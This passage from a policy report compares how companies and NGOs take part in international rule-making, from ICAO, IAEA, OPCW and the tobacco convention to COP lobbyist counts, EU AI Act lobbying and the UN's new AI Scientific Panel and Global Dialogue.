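4. **Vote.** The Council, made up of 36 states, adopts the standard by a two-thirds majority, as Poland's Civil Aviation Authority explains in its guide to the process.
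5. **Disapproval.** Under Article 90 of the convention, the standard takes effect unless a majority of all ICAO members register their disapproval, normally within three months.

No state has to ratify the standard. Under Article 38, a state that cannot or will not comply must notify ICAO of how its own rules differ. ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices* calls for immediate notice, and the convention allows 60 days when ICAO amends a standard. IFATCA's *Making SARPs*, written for air traffic controllers, says that states can file differences electronically. ICAO publishes them so that airlines and other governments know what to expect.

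A state does not need ICAO's permission to keep a rule that differs from an ICAO standard, but it has to declare the difference. For example, ICAO set a standard requiring cockpit voice recorders on large new aircraft built from 2021 to keep the last 25 hours of sound. The United States continued to require only two hours until Congress ordered a change in 2024.

A state that opts out of an ICAO standard can still have its aircraft refused or its airlines restricted abroad. Other states need not recognise its pilot licences and airworthiness certificates if these fall below ICAO's minimum standards. The United States also assesses whether other countries supervise their airlines to ICAO's standards. After it downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could not add new US routes until it restored the rating in 2023.

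Industry's main opportunity is in the second step. The International Air Transport Association represents airlines, and a separate council of aerospace associations represents manufacturers. Both supply experts to panels and can observe the Air Navigation Commission, but neither votes in the Council. The pilots' federation has much the same role. Its magazine, InterPilot (2016), advises sending the same representative to every panel meeting and describes the last chance for input, at the Commission's final review, as very limited. Organisations shut out of the UN's cybersecurity talks made a similar complaint about late input.

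States accepted ICAO's system because each has a direct interest in the safety of foreign aircraft over its territory, and because the right to file a difference made agreeing less risky. Airlines also benefit, since they would otherwise have to meet different technical rules in each country.

### Nuclear inspectors enter through the state

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Only states vote in its General Conference and on its 35-member Board of Governors, but private companies run many of the plants its inspectors visit. In Japan, for example, a company whose main shareholders are electricity firms runs the enrichment and reprocessing site at Rokkasho.

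International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors can enter a company's nuclear plant because the state has consented twice. The state first joins the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. It then concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which the agency's Board approves and which defines what inspectors may see. National law requires companies to keep records and admit inspectors. If a company refuses, the IAEA takes the matter up with the government, not with the company.

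Most of the technical information comes from the operator. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 60. Its books should show 90 kilograms. If the measured stock is 89.5, half a kilogram is unaccounted for, and inspectors must judge whether measurement error could explain the gap. They check the company's figures with their own measurements, seals and cameras. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb.

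Industry influenced the nuclear inspection rules through governments. In the 1960s, West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would interrupt production or leak trade secrets, while competitors in nuclear-armed states escaped inspection. In December 1967, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civilian plants to inspection too. The model agreement that IAEA members completed in 1971 requires the agency to avoid undue interference in the running of plants and to protect commercial secrets. It also limits routine inspections to agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities.

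Because their access was narrow, IAEA inspectors missed a secret weapons programme that Iraq ran partly in buildings at a complex they had been visiting regularly. Inspectors discovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. States responded in 1997 with a model for additional agreements that give inspectors more information and wider access. Each state decides whether to sign one.

The system rests on a bargain in which states without nuclear weapons renounced them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. They also wanted assurance that their neighbours would not acquire nuclear weapons. The five nuclear-armed states that the treaty recognises accepted no general duty to admit inspectors, although all five have volunteered some civilian sites for inspection. A state can also end its consent, as North Korea did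 when it expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the treaty the next month. The IAEA's Board can report such a state to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response.

### The chemical industry helped to design its own inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, reaches further into private business because ordinary factories handle chemicals that can also go into weapons. Thiodiglycol is used in inks and dyes but can be turned into mustard gas in one chemical step. The convention sorts chemicals into lists by risk and sets quantities above which a plant must declare its activities. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections.

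A company reports to its national authority, which passes a declaration to the OPCW. The OPCW selects a plant and notifies the government at least 48 hours before inspecting a higher-risk site, or 120 hours before inspecting most others. Government officials escort the inspectors, who compare records and equipment with the declaration. Under "managed access", the plant can cover sensitive equipment or restrict a route if it offers another way to answer the inspectors' question.

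National law can both support and limit international inspections. Under a US statute of 1998, the government can ask a judge for a warrant if a plant's owner refuses entry. But the statute also lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain, and it bars inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis.

The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, private or military. The OPCW's 41-state Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. The right to demand these inspections is the treaty's strongest power, but no state used it in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because governments fear a false accusation or retaliation.

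About forty states negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. Chemical companies had no vote, but during the 1980s their trade associations in the United States, Europe and Japan explained to diplomats how plants worked and which inspection methods would expose trade secrets. Companies also let governments carry out trial inspections at their plants, including an American one at an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia in 1989. Later that year, officials and industry representatives from more than 60 countries met in Canberra to discuss the treaty.

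Several features of the final text match what industry wanted, including managed access, quantity thresholds and an annex on confidentiality. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to industry, because governments also had military sites to protect, and an earlier American proposal for inspections almost anywhere at short notice had lost support in Washington too. The trial inspections probably mattered most, because they gave negotiators evidence about what inspectors could find without seeing everything.

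The companies had reasons to help. They wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons after suppliers had sold ingredients for them to Iraq in the 1980s, and the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries outside it. The main American trade association warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out, and it lobbied for ratification, which the Senate approved in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Governments needed the companies' cooperation because they could not have verified a ban without access to the factories.

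### The tobacco convention keeps an industry out of policy

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003. The convention now has more than 180 parties, including the European Union. Under Article 5.3, parties must protect their tobacco-control policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry", in accordance with national law.

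In 2008 the parties agreed non-binding guidelines on what this means. They recommend that officials meet tobacco companies only when regulation requires it, make the meetings public and refuse partnerships. They also recommend that governments keep tobacco employees off their delegations to the convention's meetings. Most UN negotiations still allow company employees to join government delegations.

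By then, lawsuits in the United States had forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. In July 2000 an expert committee reported to the WHO that companies had worked for years to undermine its tobacco programme, in part through consultants who hid their links to the industry. The WHO still let companies give evidence at public hearings in Geneva that October, just before the negotiations began.

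Health groups had better access than the tobacco industry, which was excluded. The Framework Convention Alliance, a coalition of these groups, attended as an observer, briefed delegates and gave mock "Dirty Ashtray" awards to governments that it accused of obstruction. Article 4.7 of the convention calls civil society's participation "essential". But the health groups had no vote either, so the convention was still not a multistakeholder body.

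Article 5.3 is harder to apply where the state owns all or part of the industry. China's tobacco monopoly is itself a government agency, and its officials took part in the country's treaty delegation. Japan's government holds about a third of Japan Tobacco. Under the guidelines, parties should treat state-owned tobacco companies like any others, but the governments that own them have to put this into practice.

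Although companies are excluded from policymaking, Article 10 of the convention requires parties to make manufacturers disclose the contents and emissions of their products to the authorities. The convention therefore separates giving governments facts from helping them choose a policy, two roles that often go together at the UN.

The chemical industry could keep almost all of its business under a ban on chemical weapons, but cigarette companies could not under a treaty meant to reduce smoking. This probably explains more of the difference in how the two industries were treated than their general reputations do. It suggests judging a company's role by how much its income depends on the activity that states want to restrict.

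### The six bodies compared

| Body | Who proposes | Who drafts | Who votes | Whom the rules bind | Who supplies technical information | Why states accepted the arrangement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ILO | Governments, employers and unions; the Governing Body sets the agenda | Secretariat and three-group committees | Government, employer and worker delegates | States that ratify | Secretariat, governments, employers, unions | Fear of revolution; unequal labour costs |
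| ITU | States and Sector Members for standards; states for treaties | Study groups that include companies; states for treaties | States on treaties; companies join in approving most technical standards | States that ratify treaties; standards are voluntary | Company and government engineers | Networks had to connect, and companies ran many of them |
| ICAO | States, committees and panels | Panels of government and industry experts | 36 states on the Council | States, unless they file a difference | Regulators, airlines, manufacturers, pilots, accident investigators | Shared safety needs and a right to opt out |
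| IAEA | States and the secretariat | States and the secretariat | States | States with safeguards agreements; companies through national law | Plant operators, with checks by inspectors | Civilian technology, a promise of disarmament and assurance about neighbours |
| OPCW | States | States, with advice and trial inspections from industry | States | States that join; companies through national law | Companies, national authorities, inspectors | A ban needed access to factories; industry wanted workable rules and open trade |
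| Tobacco convention | States | States, with health groups as observers | States and the European Union | Parties; companies through national law | WHO, researchers, health groups; companies under compulsion | Evidence that the industry had undermined health policy |

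## Does access to international bodies give companies and NGOs influence?

Access sometimes gives companies and NGOs influence, but researchers have measured access much better than influence. Access means being able to reach the people who write the text, by speaking, submitting wording or talking to delegates in private, which is more than just attending. A participant has influence if the outcome differs from what states would have agreed without it. Researchers can establish attendance from participant lists, and much of access from rules and meeting records. Nobody can observe what states would have agreed otherwise, so claims about influence always rest partly on inference.

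### What the large studies measured

*Explaining the transnational design of international organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer, Squatrito and Jönsson, 2014) provides the broadest evidence on access. It records the formal access that 298 bodies of 50 international organisations gave to outsiders, including NGOs, multinational companies and philanthropic foundations, between 1950 and 2010.

The study found that international organisations had opened up to outsiders in every region and policy area. They tended to be more open where they needed outsiders' resources and where more member states were democracies, and less open where states worried about their sovereignty. The study also concluded that earlier research had exaggerated how much a new belief in participation explained this opening, because it had concentrated on unusually open organisations.

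Stockholm University describes the dataset as a record of openness, so it does not measure influence. Two committees that invite written submissions can be equally open formally, even if one never reads them and the other copies them into its decisions. The data also end in 2010, well before states blocked dozens of applicants from the UN's cybersecurity talks.

A later survey came closer to measuring influence. For *NGO Influence in International Organizations* (2015), Tallberg, Dellmuth and colleagues surveyed more than 400 NGOs involved in the UN's central bodies, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the African Union, the Council of Europe or the Organization of American States, and also interviewed officials.

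One argument is that NGOs trade information for access. Suppose UNEP is preparing a policy on mangrove forests and has nobody on the coast of Madagascar. A local NGO knows where people are cutting the trees, so officials invite it to a consultation. The NGO selects facts that favour protection. The officials expect this, but they don't have the resources to check everything, so they accept some bias in return for information they lack. The resulting policy differs somewhat from the one they would have written alone.

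The survey results supported this argument for the UN and UNEP, and partly for the three regional organisations. Tallberg and colleagues found mixed or no support for the rival explanations that NGOs gain influence through money, alliances with other NGOs or public campaigns. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *How to be heard as a small fish in a big pond* (2016), a summary for general readers, advises NGOs to get involved early in UNEP's decision-making, when they have most influence.

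The study relied on survey questions, so its results depend heavily on how NGOs judge their own success. Officials may also ask an NGO they already respect for more information and invite it to more meetings, in which case influence would lead to access as well as access to influence.

Money may matter more than its weak result in the survey suggests. Tallberg and colleagues cite research showing that richer groups are over-represented at World Trade Organization, climate and biodiversity meetings. Money may therefore have its main effect before the survey begins, by determining which NGOs become involved at all.

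The survey did not cover companies, but the theory probably applies to AI labs too. It comes partly from research on interest groups in American and European politics, and labs know things about their models that most governments cannot find out for themselves.

### Company staff on shipping delegations

At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, company employees often sit on national delegations. InfluenceMap, a think tank that tracks corporate lobbying, reported in *Corporate capture of the International Maritime Organization* (2017) that 31 per cent of the countries at a recent environment committee meeting had business representatives on their delegations. Countries count towards this figure whether they had one business representative or a delegation made up entirely of them. The New York Times reported in *Tasked to Fight Climate Change,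 a Secretive U.N. Agency Does the Opposite* (2021) that about one in four individual delegates came from industry.

The same article described a case that is better evidence about influence than either figure. A company in Virginia runs the Marshall Islands' ship registry, and its staff had long represented the country at the IMO. In 2015 the foreign minister, Tony de Brum, went to London and asked for a target to cut shipping emissions. The country's position was very different once a minister spoke for it. But the government must have wanted that change before it sent him, and the IMO did not adopt his proposal that year.

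Industry does not always get what it wants at the IMO. In October 2025, states voted 57 to 49 to postpone for a year a decision on charging ships for some of their emissions. The International Chamber of Shipping, the main shipowners' association, had supported the plan, though some large Greek owners opposed it. The United States had threatened countries that backed the plan with tariffs and visa restrictions, which probably influenced the vote more than anything the association could offer.

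### Counting fossil-fuel lobbyists

The best-known counts of industry representatives come from the UN's annual climate conferences, or COPs. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of about 450 organisations, has published counts since 2021. The first four figures below come from Kick Big Polluters Out (2025) and the last from AFP's *Fossil fuel lobbyists out in force at Amazon climate talks* (2025).

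| Conference | Fossil-fuel lobbyists counted |
| --- | --- |
| COP26, Glasgow, 2021 | 503 |
| COP27, Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | 636 |
| COP28, Dubai, 2023 | 2,456 |
| COP29, Baku, 2024 | 1,773 |
| COP30, Belém, 2025 | 1,602 |

The COP30 total was lower than at the previous two conferences, but fewer people attended, so it made up 3.8 per cent of participants, the highest share so far.

*KBPO's fossil fuel lobbyist research* (2025) explains how the Kick Big Polluters Out coalition identifies fossil fuel lobbyists. Researchers go through the UN's provisional list of participants line by line and use a script to find people they identified in earlier years. Fact-checkers review the results. A person counts as a lobbyist if either their stated employer or the delegation they registered with meets the coalition's definition of a fossil fuel interest. The definition covers companies with significant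 business in extracting, refining, trading or transporting fossil fuels, or in selling electricity made from them. It also covers trade associations in which such companies have a significant role. It excludes banks and consultancies with clients in many industries.

Kick Big Polluters Out labels people "lobbyists" based on their affiliation, and acknowledges that it has no way to track what they do at the conference. Its 2025 list included staff of the Danish wind company Ørsted, which still trades gas, and of the French utility EDF, which gets most of its power from nuclear plants. It also included the Venice Sustainability Foundation, because the oil company Eni is a member.

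The coalition had counted all 148 of the International Chamber of Commerce's delegates, but the chamber objected that only three came from fossil-fuel firms, according to e-mc2.gr's *Fossil fuel lobbyists outnumber all Cop30 delegations except Brazil, report says* (2025). Removing the other 145 would cut the total to 1,457, or about 3.5 per cent of participants, which does not change the overall picture much.

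The count can also be too low, because researchers can identify only the links that participants disclose. At COP30, 54 per cent of people on national delegations either withheld their affiliation or chose a vague category such as "guest", according to an analysis by the anti-corruption group Transparency International, cited by AFP. Better disclosure can therefore raise the count. The UN climate secretariat tightened its disclosure requirements for COP28, when the count almost quadrupled. But that conference was also unusually large and took place in an oil-producing country, so it is unclear how much each factor contributed to the increase.

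The count for COP31, held in Antalya in November 2026, does not continue the earlier series. Head Topics' *Fossil Fuel Delegations Dominate Cop31 Antalya Climate Summit* (2026) reports that the coalition has increasingly focused on companies and associations it accuses of obstructing climate policy, and that it identified 103 such groups. *Szare eminencje na szczycie klimatycznym*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, gives other campaigners' counts of 700 lobbyists for carbon capture and 260 for food and farming. Adding these totals together would count some people twice, since oil companies such as ExxonMobil also promote carbon capture.

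### From a badge to an outcome

The type of badge fossil fuel lobbyists hold is a better guide to their access than the number who attend. Transparency International's *Lack of transparency over lobbying at UN climate talks undermines public trust* found that nearly 70 per cent of the 1,773 lobbyists counted at COP29 attended with state delegations. Most of these held "overflow" badges, which governments give to people outside their core team, but 339 were registered as negotiators. At COP30, at least 164 had government badges that admitted them to closed sessions, according to The Independent's *Cop30 climate talks in Brazil see record presence of fossil fuel lobbyists*. For COP31, Down To Earth's *COP31* (2026) reports 31 on official negotiating delegations, 222 on additional national badges, 203 with NGOs and 45 as guests of the Turkish hosts.

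*Tracing inclusivity at UNFCCC conferences through side events and interest group dynamics* (Xie, Escher and colleagues, 2025) examined how 2,347 people on the coalition's COP28 list gained access to the conference. State-owned oil companies mostly came through governments, especially in developing countries, while international oil companies relied more on business associations in rich ones. The paper also analysed who organised energy events alongside the negotiations between 2011 and 2023. Organisations that had given badges to fossil-fuel representatives made up 16 per cent of the network of organisers and mostly hosted events on renewable energy. Groups campaigning against fossil fuels worked together much more closely.

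This suggests that the industry did not rely mainly on public events to shape the talks. It may have used private conversations and national governments, but Xie and colleagues could not trace those, and they say little is known about how these delegates shape negotiations.

COP28 illustrates the problem. It had the highest count of lobbyists, yet it produced the first COP decision to call on countries to transition away from fossil fuels. That looks like a defeat for the lobbyists, but the same decision endorsed carbon capture, which oil and gas companies favour, and the language on fossil fuels might have been stronger without their lobbying. Oil-exporting governments also had their own reasons to weaken the wording. During the talks, the press published a leaked letter in which OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, urged its members to reject any text aimed at fossil fuels rather than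 emissions. Since COPs decide by consensus, a few governments can hold up a text without help from companies.

Evidence about what companies want can help in assessing their influence. EUobserver's *Will COP30 in Brazil be another corporate lobby fair?* reports on an analysis by Transparency International and InfluenceMap of 466 companies and associations that had attended COP28 or COP29. Among those most active on the energy transition, more than half opposed policies needed to achieve it. Nearly nine in ten companies had not clearly supported the Paris Agreement in the previous two years, but silence is weaker evidence of what they want than opposition. Neither figure shows whether the companies got what they wanted.

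### Companies in European AI rule-making

The European Union's AI Act relies on technical standards to spell out many of its requirements. A company that follows an official European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, so the people who write the standards have considerable power over what the law means in practice. The committee responsible is known as JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias baked in* (2025) that 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members worked for companies or consultancies, while about 9 per cent came from civil society.

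Drafting is a higher form of participation than most companies get at the UN. But counting members by employer does not show whose wording was kept, and companies may disagree with each other. For example, a start-up that wants a cheap test and a consultancy that hopes to sell audits would both count as corporate members. Individual members also have no vote on the final text, because national standards bodies cast the votes.

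In *Byte by Byte* (2023), Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings that year at which senior European Commission officials discussed AI. Of these, 84 were with companies or trade associations and 12 were with civil society.

Time published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, in which it argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023). The version of the EU AI Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not treat these systems as inherently high-risk. But Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes, and some legislators may have agreed without being lobbied. The final law still gave developers of the most capable models new duties, including testing and incident reporting.

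Academic research on AI lobbying relies heavily on expert judgement. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) is a peer-reviewed study of the United States based on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen described companies influencing policy by setting the agenda, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The interviews help identify how influence might work, but they cannot measure how often it succeeds.

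In a broader European study, *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) compared the positions of more than 1,000 outside groups and companies with the outcomes of 70 legislative proposals. They found that businesses got what they wanted less often than citizen groups did. One explanation is that businesses were often defending existing rules that the Commission and Parliament wanted to change. Companies with plenty of access can still lose if the institutions writing the law disagree with them.

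### Who gets to represent civil society

Civil society's access is also uneven. Xie and colleagues found that organisers from developing countries hosted 25 per cent of energy events at COP28, although those countries have 83 per cent of the world's population. Groups representing Indigenous peoples, women and young people together organised fewer than 5 per cent. The researchers suggest that organisations in rich countries may have more capacity to arrange events.

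An NGO that has raised the money to travel may still be refused a visa. According to European Commission statistics for 2024, countries in the Schengen area, which includes Switzerland, refused about 15 per cent of short-stay visa applications worldwide but more than 40 per cent of those made in Nigeria. These figures include tourists and business travellers as well as NGO staff, but they suggest that a Nigerian group invited to a meeting in Geneva is much more likely to miss it than a French one. For meetings in New York, the 1947 agreement between the UN and the United States protects travel by NGOs with consultative status, though a late visa can keep them out of a meeting just as a refusal would.

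Some organisations that attend as NGOs work closely with a government. *China Targets* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2025) examined 106 NGOs with consultative status from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and found that 59 had close ties to the Chinese government or Communist Party. Such groups can use speaking time to defend the state and can report back on what its critics say. The number of NGOs in a meeting is therefore a poor guide to how many are independent.

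Critics may also face retaliation for speaking out. Chinese police detained the activist Cao Shunli in September 2013 as she was leaving for human-rights training in Geneva, and she died in March 2014 after becoming seriously ill in custody. The UN Secretary-General's 2023 report on reprisals described threats or retaliation against about 220 people and 25 organisations in 40 countries over roughly a year. The true number is almost certainly higher, since people who fear retaliation have reason not to report it, and others avoid the UN altogether.

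Excluding or intimidating NGO representatives is unfair, and it can also leave officials less informed. If NGOs gain influence by telling officials things they don't know, then refusing a visa to someone who has documented abuses, or frightening her into silence, keeps officials from learning what her government would not tell them.

### Expertise or capture?

Companies often defend their presence by saying they improve the rules. AFP reported that when a Greenpeace activist confronted Patrick Pouyanné, the head of TotalEnergies, at COP30, Pouyanné said he had been invited and did not think exclusion would bring progress. An oil-company representative at COP31 told Down To Earth that the industry wanted to help develop practical alternatives. Campaigners answer that the industry has a conflict of interest, and some want restrictions like those in the tobacco convention.

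The companies' argument has some historical support. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), Edward Parson credits expert panels that included many industry engineers with helping governments phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required rich countries to halve their use of the main ones, CFCs. The panels then identified workable substitutes, and by 1992 governments had agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996. Many of the engineers worked for firms that used CFCs and needed replacements, so unlike the cigarette companies, these firms could keep their business under the new rules.

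Daniel Carpenter and David Moss propose a demanding test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture should first define the public interest in a form that others can challenge. They should then show that policy shifted from that interest towards the industry's, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift. Counts of climate lobbyists fall far short of this test. OpenAI's paper meets more of it, because it shows what the company asked for and the text moved in that direction. But people still disagree about whether the change harmed the public, and other companies asked for it too.

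What companies tell negotiators is often easier to check than their motives. Suppose a lab says that a proposed safety test would take six months, and states drop the test. If independent evaluators also need six months to run it, the lab has probably supplied a useful fact. If they finish in two weeks and states still leave the test out after learning this, capture becomes a more plausible explanation, especially if the lab privately lobbied against the test.

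## What role do companies and civil society have in the UN's present AI bodies?

Companies and civil-society groups can join almost every discussion in the UN's two new AI bodies, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) consists of 40 experts who assess research on AI, and only states decide who sits on it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is an annual meeting of governments, companies, NGOs and academics, but only states decide what it concludes. The idea for both came from an earlier body in which lab executives had a much larger role.

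### An advisory body with lab executives

In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its 39 members served in a personal capacity, and states did not vote on them. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, was one of the two co-chairs. Members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton of Microsoft, as well as government officials, academics and civil-society figures such as Nighat Dad, founder of Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation. Schaake and Bremmer, whose warnings about corporate power Natorski cites, were also members.

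The members drafted the body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), so lab executives had a greater role than companies do in most UN negotiations. But the report was only advisory. It recommended a scientific panel and a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year. It also proposed a global AI fund to reduce inequalities between rich and poor countries (Rahimi-Midani, 2025, *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue*).

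States agreed to create the panel and the dialogue when they adopted the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. Companies and NGOs could comment during consultations on the Compact, but governments negotiated the wording. After adopting it, governments invited companies, NGOs and others to endorse its commitments, but endorsers could not change them.

The Compact left open how the Panel's members would be chosen and what the Dialogue would produce. Diplomats settled both questions in talks led by Costa Rica and Spain. According to Rahimi-Midani, who runs an AI company, the talks lasted eight months, and outside groups were admitted to them only twice, for a couple of hours each time.

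### What states changed in the drafts

The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325. The second, third and fourth revisions of the draft show which points were under negotiation. The UN published the third in June 2025 and the fourth in July.

| Issue | Second revision | Third revision (June) | Fourth revision (July) | Final text (August) |
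| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates' conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Limit on Panel members | None | Two per nationality | Two per affiliation | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Nominations that get "due consideration" | From states and others | From states and others | None mentioned | From states |
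| What follows the Dialogues | A chapter on AI in the Compact's review | A resolution on AI governance | A declaration open to endorsement by all stakeholders | "Common understandings" among states |

The Panel's membership rules became stricter for companies during drafting. The June draft allowed no more than two members of the same nationality but did not limit how many could come from one lab. The July draft added a limit per lab but removed the one on nationality, so a large country could have supplied dozens of members. The final text includes both limits.

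States also dropped the reference to nominations from "others". This probably made little practical difference, because anyone could still apply through an open call. But the Secretary-General now has to give due consideration to government nominees, and has no such duty towards NGO nominees.

The biggest change for companies and NGOs is in paragraph 8, on the outcome of the Dialogues. In July, states were considering a declaration on priorities for AI governance, which governments would have negotiated and companies and NGOs could then have endorsed, as they could with the Compact. The final text replaces the declaration with "common understandings", which sounds weaker, and leaves out endorsement. But the diplomats in charge are now to take account of "contributions from other stakeholders", which was not in the July draft. NGOs may well have gained from this change, since they have more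 chance of changing a text that governments are still discussing than one they can only sign.

### Who may discuss and who may agree

The General Assembly's resolution opens the Global Dialogue to "Governments and all relevant stakeholders" to discuss cooperation and share experience (paragraph 4). The Dialogue can meet for up to two days a year, with a plenary for everyone, a segment for senior government figures, a presentation by the Scientific Panel and thematic discussions (paragraph 5).

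Under paragraph 7, the President of the General Assembly appoints two Co-Chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary, which no one else, including other governments, has a right to approve. The 2026 Co-Chairs were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Under paragraph 8, the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, are asked to hold "intergovernmental consultations" on the common understandings.

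Suppose an NGO wants the UN to call for independent testing of frontier AI before release. It can go through these steps:

1. It sends in a written submission before the Dialogue.
2. It registers and applies to speak in the session on safety.
3. The Co-Chairs decide whether to mention its idea in their summary.
4. Governments decide in 2027 whether to put the idea into the common understandings. They have to "agree" on these, which at the UN usually means consensus, so a few determined states could keep it out.
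5. The General Assembly takes up the common understandings when it reviews the Compact, and can use or ignore them.

The NGO takes part in the first two steps, then depends on two ambassadors and after that on governments. A lab that wanted the opposite result would be in the same position, though it may have easier access to its host government.

Nothing in this process binds companies or states, and Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* describes the Dialogue as a discussion forum without binding outputs. This is probably one reason why states admit so many non-state participants, as with the Internet Governance Forum. Resolution 79/325 has no equivalent of the no-objection procedure that Russia used to keep dozens of organisations out of the UN's cybersecurity talks.

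States also excluded military AI from the work of both bodies, so a government that wants to discuss what a lab sells to defence ministries will have to do it elsewhere. This matters for labs because both a hospital and an army can use the same model. Guterres said at the Dialogue that AI does not respect the line between civilian and military use (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

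### How the Scientific Panel's members were chosen

The Secretary-General's open call for the Scientific Panel drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations. That is about 65 for each place. He announced his list of 40 on 4 February 2026. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists two people each from Germany and the United States, the most the resolution allows from one country.

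The General Assembly then appointed all 40 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Under majority voting, the United States could not block the appointments alone, even though it hosts most of the leading labs. A no-objection procedure would have let it do so.

Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington writes that the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI come from academia, companies, civil society, government and international organisations. Their three-year terms run until 11 February 2029. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists them by name and country, but their employers are more useful for identifying possible conflicts of interest. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, listed under Ethiopia, is a researcher at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, and Joëlle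 Barral of France is a research director at Google DeepMind. At least one frontier lab therefore has an employee on the Panel, though she officially represents only herself.

Company employees on the Panel have more influence than company delegates at the Dialogue, because Panel members write the report. But the Panel's job is to analyse existing research, and the General Assembly asked for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Assembly gave the Panel no power to demand test results or other internal documents from a lab. The Panel can consult outside experts informally, so a lab with no employees on the Panel can still offer information and choose what to offer.

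The UN's AI panel also has to work fast. CFR's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* compares the panel's yearly report with the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which take six or seven years each. The IPCC's long cycle leaves time for extensive review of drafts. A faster cycle suits a technology that changes every few months, but it gives outside scientists less time to catch a claim that favours a contributor's employer.

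### Is the Panel independent?

The Panel presented its preliminary report in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Two days later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the Panel had not shown itself to be independent of either companies or states. They said they had no evidence of capture and did not doubt the members' integrity, but objected that outsiders had no way to check.

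The donors named in the report were the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private funder whose wealth comes from the technology sector. The report did not give amounts or conditions. States had invited such support in paragraph 11 of resolution 79/325, which encourages companies, foundations and governments to fund both bodies, as long as the contributions are made public. Naming the donors may satisfy that wording, but it doesn't show how much of the work each one paid for.

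The resolution's rules on personal interests are even looser. Candidates must disclose their interests when nominated and keep the disclosure up to date, but the resolution doesn't require anyone to publish it. A member who works for a lab, for example, must declare her job and any financial interests that might affect her impartiality, but the resolution doesn't bar her from drafting a passage that compares labs' safety tests. Tucker and colleagues want published declarations, a standing committee on conflicts of interest, and rules on when members must step aside. They point out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a committee review them.

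They also criticised the Panel's evidence. The Panel warned that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do relied heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. The Panel probably could not have avoided this entirely, since labs know more than anyone else about their newest models, but it could have marked which figures came from a company with an interest in the answer.

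Tucker and colleagues' complaint about the report's priorities is weaker evidence of company influence. They ask why the report gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and much less to the harms of existing systems, and they note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. If that match explains the emphasis, the influence came from academics' own interests. Most non-governmental groups in the UN's written consultation had also put safety at the top of their lists, although "safety" there could mean much more than preventing catastrophe.

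The Panel is in some ways more independent of states than the IPCC. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. Tucker and colleagues say it is unclear whether the new Panel faces anything similar, but resolution 79/325 contains no such step. The Panel's co-chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views, and then the Panel presents its own report. Governments' main power over the Panel is to appoint its members and decide whether it continues. Some governments wanted more control. Rahimi-Midani reports that during the negotiations Iran said the selection of experts must remain under member states' authority.

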